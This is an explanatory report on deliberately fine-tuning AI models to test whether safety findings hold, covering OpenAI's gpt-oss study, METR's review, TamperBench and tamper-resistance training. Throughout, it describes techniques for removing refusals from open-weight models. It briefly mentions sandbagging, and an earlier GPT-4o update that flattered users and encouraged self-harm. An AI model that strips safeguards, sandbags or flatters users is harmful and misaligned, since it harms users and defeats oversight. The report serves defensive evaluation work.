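# Fine-tuning an AI model on purpose to test whether its safety findings hold

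## Why change a model before testing it?

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Evaluators normally test the released model, exactly as its developer publishes or deploys it. In a stricter design, they then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks, and repeat the test. The fine-tuning data can be harmful or harmless. The modified model may behave quite differently from the original, so evaluators repeat the test to see whether a reassuring first result still holds.

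Testing a model after fine-tuning it matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models describe no tests after such fine-tuning. These tests also matter for models that stay on a company's servers, because some companies let customers fine-tune them for a fee, and weights can leak.

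### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are the model's weights, which training adjusts to reduce its mistakes. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the first and largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The refusals that a safety test measures therefore come largely from fine-tuning, which makes it less surprising that more fine-tuning can remove them.

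In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts paired with the desired answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies a scoring rule. The model generates answers, the rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than writing one. An attacker can misuse supervised fine-tuning by writing compliant answers to harmful requests, or reinforcement learning by rewarding compliance with them.

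Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is $W_0 + PQ$, where $P$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $Q$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. With $d = k = 12{,}288$ and $r = 4$, training adjusts about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the file that stores the adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

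*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at $r = 1$. It falls behind when the dataset holds more information than the added matrices can store. Removing refusals takes little data, so LoRA is probably a fair stand-in for the fine-tuning an attacker would do for that purpose. It is less representative of fine-tuning meant to teach a model a large new field.

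### Capability, safeguard, disposition

Safety findings come in three kinds, and fine-tuning affects each differently. A capability finding is about what a model can do, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol. A safeguard finding is about what it refuses to do. A disposition finding is about how it tends to act in certain conditions, such as whether it flatters a user who is wrong.

Capability and safeguards are easy to confuse, because a model that refuses an exam question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately with two sets of questions. The capability set has nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The answer is read from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, so even a model that is about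 to refuse gives one. The safeguard set has about 1,100 openly dangerous requests and measures how often the model complies. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the paper's estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities". A knowledgeable model that nearly always refuses scores close to zero, but its score rises sharply if someone removes its refusals, even though the model has learned nothing new.

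Dispositions need a different kind of measurement from abilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call them propensities and point out that more is not always better. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity lies between a lower and an upper limit. In one of their examples, a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance and 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The second option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), but a reckless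 model and a timid one would both fail to choose it, even if they were good at arithmetic.

Fine-tuning can establish a model's capabilities more readily than its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave. If an evaluator trains a model until it builds a working exploit, the modified model has that capability. But training a model until it lies shows only that training can produce lying, which is no surprise, and leaves open how the released model tends to behave. Safeguards and dispositions overlap, since refusing is also a tendency. Safeguards are distinct because developers train them in as a barrier against misuse, and attackers have a reason to remove them.

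### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

Evaluators usually look for bad behaviour by searching for prompts that bring it out. This gives only a lower bound on how harmful the model's answers can be, because prompts they didn't try may bring out far worse answers than any they found.

Testers cannot try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ such strings, and real prompts are often much longer.

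Che and colleagues take their remedy from safety engineering, where designers make a building bear several times the load it will carry in use. Changing the weights is a harsher stress than any prompt, and in their experiments fine-tuning usually brought out at least as much from a model as the best prompt attack did. The analogy is limited, because physics explains why a floor that holds five tonnes will hold one. No comparable law connects a model's behaviour after fine-tuning with its behaviour under an unseen prompt, so the evidence for that connection comes only from experiments.

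Testing an open-weight model with prompts alone is not enough, because an attacker can also fine-tune it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal tests have "one key flaw", which is that they examine only the released version of a model.

### Three purposes

Evaluators fine-tune a model on purpose for three reasons, and the choice of training data follows from the reason.

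One reason to change a model before testing it is to imitate an attacker. This is called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and its simplest form tests safeguards. The Safety Gap Toolkit, for example, includes a training set of just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. If the evaluators also train the model in a dangerous field, they test how good an attacker could make it in that field.

Another reason is to imitate ordinary customers, who adapt a model to their own documents or tasks and mean no harm. This is called benign fine-tuning, and it tests whether safeguards survive training that isn't meant to weaken them. It can test dispositions in the same way. For example, a model that was honest on release may no longer be honest after a company has trained it to sell insurance. Dombrowski and colleagues cover benign fine-tuning with sets of 50 and 1,000 examples that contain only safe answers.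 They describe an indirect danger, in which a well-meaning company weakens the refusals without noticing and then offers the adapted model to the public, where malicious users find it.

The remaining reason to change a model is to learn something about the original that ordinary testing does not show. A model may have an ability that prompts fail to bring out, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A little fine-tuning may reveal the ability. This method mainly tests for capabilities, though in principle it can also test for a concealed disposition. It is useful even if no outsider will ever modify the model.

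An evaluator imitating an attacker should train the model as heavily as the attacker could, but one looking for a hidden ability should use as little training as will work. Heavy training might teach the model a skill it didn't already have.

### The worst case as a formula

For the imitated attack, the quantity of interest is

$$H_{\max}(B,u)=\max\{\,H(M)\;:\;M\in R(M_0,B),\;\;U(M)\ge(1-u)\,U(M_0)\,\}$$

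Here $M_0$ is the released model, $M$ is any candidate modified model, and $R(M_0,B)$ is the set of models that someone can produce from $M_0$ within the budget $B$. $H(M)$ scores how harmful a model's answers are, $U(M)$ scores how useful the model is in general, and $u$ is the largest fraction of usefulness that the attacker may sacrifice. $H_{\max}$ is the highest harm score among the models that are within the budget and still useful enough. With $B = 0$, the only candidate is the released model, so $H_{\max}$ is the ordinary test score. Raising $B$ or $u$ can only add candidates, so $H_{\max}$ cannot fall.

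In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this to tampering, which is any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while answering) that weakens its safeguards. They measure $H$ with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are. They measure $U$ with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They run 40 trials with different training settings for each pair of model and attack, discard every trial that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth ($u$ = 10%), and keep the most harmful of the rest. Forty trials don't cover every possible setting, so the result is again a lower bound, this time on the harmfulness of the worst modified model.

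The limit on lost usefulness exists because damaging a model can easily inflate its measured harmfulness. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on an exam with ten options per question, down from 59%. Guessing would score about 10%. Such a model would agree to help with a weapon but would probably get the chemistry wrong.

The 10% figure is still a judgement call. Harmfulness rose further when the researchers allowed a 20% loss, and they grant that an attack can succeed without meeting any such limit. An attacker who cares about one narrow skill may not mind if the model gets worse at history and law. One argument for using MMLU-Pro as the measure is that when a modified model lost a tenth or more of its score, it usually lost as much on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding.

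The budget is harder to define. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing power and effort as possible units, and the field has not settled on one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early formal treatment, distinguishes strong resistance, which holds against unlimited training steps, from weak resistance, which only puts the attack beyond the budget of the attacker in question. *Representation Noising* (2024) expresses resistance as the smallest number of training steps that raises the harm score above a chosen threshold. In the notation above, this natural measure of tamper resistance is the smallest $B$ at which $H_{\max}(B,u)$ exceeds the threshold.

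*Gradient Immunity* (2026) gives a practical reason for limiting the attacker's budget in these tests. An attacker with far greater resources could train or repurpose a separate harmful model, so protecting the model being tested would matter less.

### Two models with the same score

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator gives two models the same 100 harmful requests, and each model refuses 99. The evaluator then fine-tunes both models on growing numbers of harmful examples and repeats the test each time. At every stage, both models stay within the limit on lost usefulness.

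| Harmful training examples | Requests answered by Model 1 | Requests answered by Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 10 | 95 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 95 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| 10,000 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

An ordinary safety report contains only the first row, where both models have a 99% refusal rate. Model 1 loses its refusals after fine-tuning on 10 examples, which one person could write in an evening, while Model 2 loses them only after 10,000. A developer choosing which model to release with open weights would want to know this difference, but couldn't learn it from the refusal rate.

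How much the thousandfold difference matters depends largely on how hard the training data is to get. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether obtaining the data is a serious obstacle. If a suitable dataset is already online, an attacker only has to spend slightly more to fine-tune Model 2. If the attacker has to write the examples and needs expertise to do it, Model 2's advantage could be large. That advantage also ends once someone removes Model 2's refusals and uploads the result, because others can then use that copy without any fine-tuning.

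These figures also don't show how either model would behave after a clinic trained it on 10,000 harmless appointment records. Model 2 might hold up better there too, but the evaluator would have to test that separately.

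## How do developers estimate the worst case before releasing a model's weights?

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not recall the downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer therefore has to estimate, before releasing a model's weights, how dangerous other people could make the model.

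OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, in which Wallace and colleagues introduced the term malicious fine-tuning, is the main public example of such an estimate. To assess absolute risk, they asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to "High" capability, a fixed level defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they would have without it. They also asked about marginal risk, which is the danger that releasing gpt-oss would add to what existing open-weight models already made possible.

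The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, that models will speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that area, and they doubted that a little more training would change this.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The assumed attacker knows machine learning well, has good tools for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. But the attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

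The difference between this attacker and one who could train a model from scratch is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker presumably lacks expertise, training data and the money for experiments that fail.

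OpenAI acted as the attacker itself, using the reinforcement learning tools it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few criminals have tools this good, but they may not need them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into four levels: ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Ordinary users can download what stronger attackers produce, so a test against a strong attacker is relevant even if most people who misuse the model are weak attackers.

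### Removing the refusals

In the first stage, Wallace and colleagues gave the model more reinforcement learning and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, which made it a helpful-only model, one that complies with requests the released model would refuse. They found that this kind of training does not necessarily lower scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam.

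Testing only the released version of a model can understate the worst case, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, requires long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

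### Training it in biology

In addition to the anti-refusal training, the team trained the biology version to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. They also trained it on biology tasks, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it had trailed human experts the most in early experiments.

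They then compared it with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They used a helpful-only version of o3 because a determined user might get the same answers from the ordinary version with jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful question into innocent ones.

| Test | What it asks | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
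| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that experts seldom write down | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

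The one-point lead is probably noise. The study used a nearly finished version of the model. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the final release, o3 ranks first on that test as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek) with browsing.

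Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and from the browser. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, and removing refusals is cheap, so an attacker with a much smaller budget could probably get a good part of the same improvement, which makes the size of the budget less reassuring. Training in biology, the expensive part, seems to have added less. Even after practice aimed at debugging protocols, the model remained worse at it than the experts.

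### Training it to hack

The cybersecurity version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

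Training helped very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3 in OpenAI's model card.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps. Every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success, while the model card reports that none solved any scenario.

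Fine-tuning did much less here than in biology for two reasons. The released gpt-oss never refused on these cybersecurity tests, so the anti-refusal stage had nothing to remove. Browsing also rarely helped. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general mistakes that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output, dropping promising approaches and guessing. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in these general skills, so a few hundred puzzles were unlikely to add much. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, and had the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

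An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for how repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If $p$ were 10%, for example, the model would then need about 13 attempts to reach a pass@$k$ of 75%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would need about 173, because matching the effect of $n$ independent attempts would take $n^2$ attempts.

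For the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation, and the study's graph caption says it is 50% that would take hundreds of attempts. How much protection the need for so many attempts offers depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but on a live network each failure gives the defenders a chance to catch the attacker.

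### Why the worst case is a lower bound

The true worst case ($H_{\max}$ in "Why change a model before testing it?") is the harm score of the most harmful model an attacker could produce within a budget while keeping it useful. OpenAI produced only a handful of candidates, so another team with the same budget might have produced a more dangerous one.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their estimate may fall short of the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model a browser and a terminal but didn't have it hand out parts of a task to other models, a method that had already improved results for other researchers. They also did no new pre-training, the stage where a model gets most of its knowledge. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology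 from the pre-training data, and an attacker could try putting it back. Wallace and colleagues had some evidence that this wouldn't bring an easy gain, because gpt-oss did no worse in biology than a comparable OpenAI model trained without the same cuts to its biology data.

A test before release can also underestimate the worst case, because it uses the methods that exist at the time and the weights stay available for years. Somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can still fine-tune it today with better data and tools.

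The tests can overestimate or underestimate the danger, because most of them are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as spotting a mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. A model might pass them and still be no use to a terrorist, or fail them and be useful in a way nobody measured.

If OpenAI's own attack had pushed gpt-oss to the High level, it would have shown that a real attacker could do the same. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that attackers can't reach that level, and its strength depends on how much effort the testers made and how far below the level the model remained. The closer the model came, the less the testers can have missed without their conclusion being wrong.

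### METR's review and the missing thresholds

Outsiders could not see that distance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its public account. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether to release the weights. At the start, METR saw an early draft of the study and results from the same method applied to o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

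METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as high urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, one of four biology tests in an earlier set. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three, so ProtocolQA seemed to be the last test keeping a model of that strength out of the High category. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added more training on protocol errors and built TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that are not online for a model to have memorised. These changes seem to have improved the study considerably.

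METR and OpenAI report different counts of the recommendations that OpenAI followed. METR writes that OpenAI's model card shows 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8: 5 on elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do), 2 on additional tests, 1 on other information and none on mitigations. In the card, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency, but gives no figure for METR alone.

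The missing ninth item is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI lists that request as implemented, while METR counts it as only partly met. OpenAI published expert scores for individual tests, and treats the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an "indicative threshold". But it did not publish a rule for combining these scores, such as how many expert baselines a model must beat to count as High. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

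This seems to me the weakest point of an otherwise careful study, and the tests themselves cannot repair it.

Readers can check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, but they have to trust OpenAI's claim that o3 was below the High capability threshold, and they cannot tell how far below.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with untouched rivals

To assess marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. When gpt-oss had no fine-tuning or browsing, another open-weight model usually matched or came close to its score. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

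The comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as possible but did not do the same to the rivals, although it used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on Gryphon Free Response. In a hypothetical example, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 62 and a rival scores 58 as released, so gpt-oss appears to add 4 points. If the same fine-tuning would raise the rival's score to 66, gpt-oss adds nothing.

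In general, let $N$ and $R$ be the true worst-case scores of the new model and its rival, and suppose that testing falls short of them by $e_N$ and $e_R$. The measured difference is

$$(N-e_N)-(R-e_R)=(N-R)+(e_R-e_N)$$

Testers who work hard on their own model but not on the rival make $e_R$ larger than $e_N$, so they overstate what the new model adds. This errs on the side of caution when a developer is deciding whether to release. Wallace and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a rival that beats gpt-oss despite this disadvantage is probably more capable.

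The error is less reassuring about how dangerous open-weight models are as a group. The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, but it also understated what an attacker could already do with the other three models. Fine-tuning every rival would fix this, but OpenAI decided it was too expensive.

### How small steps add up

There is a good argument for judging a release by its marginal risk. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, withholding a new one prevents little harm and gives up its benefits.

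Whether a release would advance the frontier depends on which other open-weight models are available at the time. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work. OpenAI cited the comparison with these newer models as confirming that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. Compared only with the models available a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

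The estimate also depends on what the model is compared with. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines uplift as the difference between what the model provides and what a person could put together from ordinary public sources. By that measure, a model that only matches its open-weight rivals could still provide a great deal of uplift.

A more serious problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on an invented scale where 80 marks serious danger. If every new model may exceed the best existing one by 3 points, the tenth release can reach 80, even though each developer can truthfully report that its model barely exceeded the previous best.

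Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't add safeguards after release. An absolute threshold stops risk from rising step by step with each release, but only if it stays fixed and outsiders can see it, which makes METR's complaint more serious than it might first appear.

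### The Inkling test

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's safety tests. Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested those versions on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

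Thinking Machines found that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The company published no scores for the fine-tuned versions, so nobody else can check how closely they matched the other models. It also does not say whether it removed the rival models' refusals.

The attack was apparently milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, as in the first stage of the gpt-oss study, but describes no training to make them better at biology or hacking. The result is therefore mainly evidence about what Inkling already knew, and gives less reason for confidence about what a well-funded team could teach it.

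In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines rightly says that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once a model's weights are public. It says this even though Inkling scores 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The company also says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier. It considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use because it can handle images and sound or because it is easy to customise. Wallace and colleagues had named similar gaps in their study, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up. Two models with equal test scores may differ a lot in these ways.

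### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The capability levels in the gpt-oss study are now out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. By July 2026, Thinking Machines listed 80.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80.2% for Kimi K2.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools, while the newer open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. The test setups may differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

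Hardware has also become less of an obstacle. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), Inkling-Small scores 80.2% on the same software test, and a compressed version runs on a single data-centre chip. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

Cyber ranges show the change most clearly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes for AI testing examined its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their tests, which included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared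 with 28.5 for leading American models. The gpt-oss researchers used different ranges, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, no model in their 2025 study finished a range unaided, and a year later a model that anyone can download finished one.

Kimi K3 remained well behind in other ways. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports results on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards for the comparison. They found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals probably did not hide much of its ability. Further training might still raise its scores, so these results are also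 a lower bound.

Other recent studies test open-weight models through their inputs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which accompanies a family of open models, covers 88 safety tasks in conversation and 311 tasks for agents, including openly malicious requests and harmful instructions hidden in material that the model reads, with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as comparisons. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which a cloud company commissioned, found that the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 withstood automated attacks much better than the three open-weight models. According to the study, dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Such tests help a business that wants to deploy one of these models unmodified, but not a developer who needs to estimate the worst case.

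Some developers have responded to the uncertainty by releasing models in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines proposes adding a stage in which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The company has an interest in the idea because it sells such a service, but the idea has merit because the provider could see what people train the model to do and could still cut off their access.

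## Can any safeguard survive deliberate fine-tuning?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop people from fine-tuning it, so researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. They often report that a safeguard held against thousands of harmful training examples, but outsiders who repeat the tests usually break it much sooner. The most durable safeguard so far is leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training, though an attacker with the right data can apparently add it for less than $100.

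Tamper resistance means that a safeguard still works after someone changes the model's weights, so testers have to change the weights to check it. The result also depends on how hard they try to break the safeguard, and most published claims of tamper resistance have been wrong because the testers didn't try hard enough.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

The broadest test so far is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

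The team used nine kinds of tampering:

- two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, either updating every weight or using LoRA
- two did the same with openly harmful data
- one was a multilingual version of harmful fine-tuning
- three were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with the tricks that people use in jailbreak prompts
- one left the weights alone and disturbed the model's internal activations while it answered.

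Each pair of model and attack had 40 trials, for 7,560 in total. The scores below are the worst cases within the 10% cap on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. The cap excludes badly damaged models, such as the version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 out of 1. The score reflects the quality of the answers as well as whether the model complied, so 0.74 does not mean that a model complied with 74% of requests. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

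An attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, and the LoRA version, which takes less compute, averaged 0.81.

A model's score before tampering was a poor predictor of its score afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct began at 0.64 and Mistral-7B-Base, the version without instruction training, at 0.31, yet both ended in the same narrow range. A developer's ordinary post-training also had no consistent effect. It seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with; Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama family, the instruction-trained models scored higher than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they had stopped refusing.

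Larger models did no better in a preliminary test with 30 trials per attack. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning on 64 examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The team tried the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning only on Qwen, where the large and small models scored 0.88 and 0.89. Two models and two attacks are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to think that making models larger will solve the problem.

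### Training a model against simulated attacks

To keep fine-tuning from removing a safeguard, a developer might attack the model with fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), using a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

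They began with unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model. Ordinary unlearning is fragile, and Che and colleagues undid leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples.) TAR therefore adds a second stage, in which the researchers repeated the following loop 750 times:

1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
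2. Measure how much the attack achieved.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same sort of attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any change in how the model handles ordinary text.

In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

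$A$ is a simulated attack picked at random, and $A(\theta)$ is the set of weights it produces. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the unattacked model still works normally. $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average over attacks, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Tracing how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further updates may not be feasible, so the researchers treated the attack's change to the weights as a constant added to the original weights.

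The choice of $L_{\text{attack}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction errors, it learned to raise them sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

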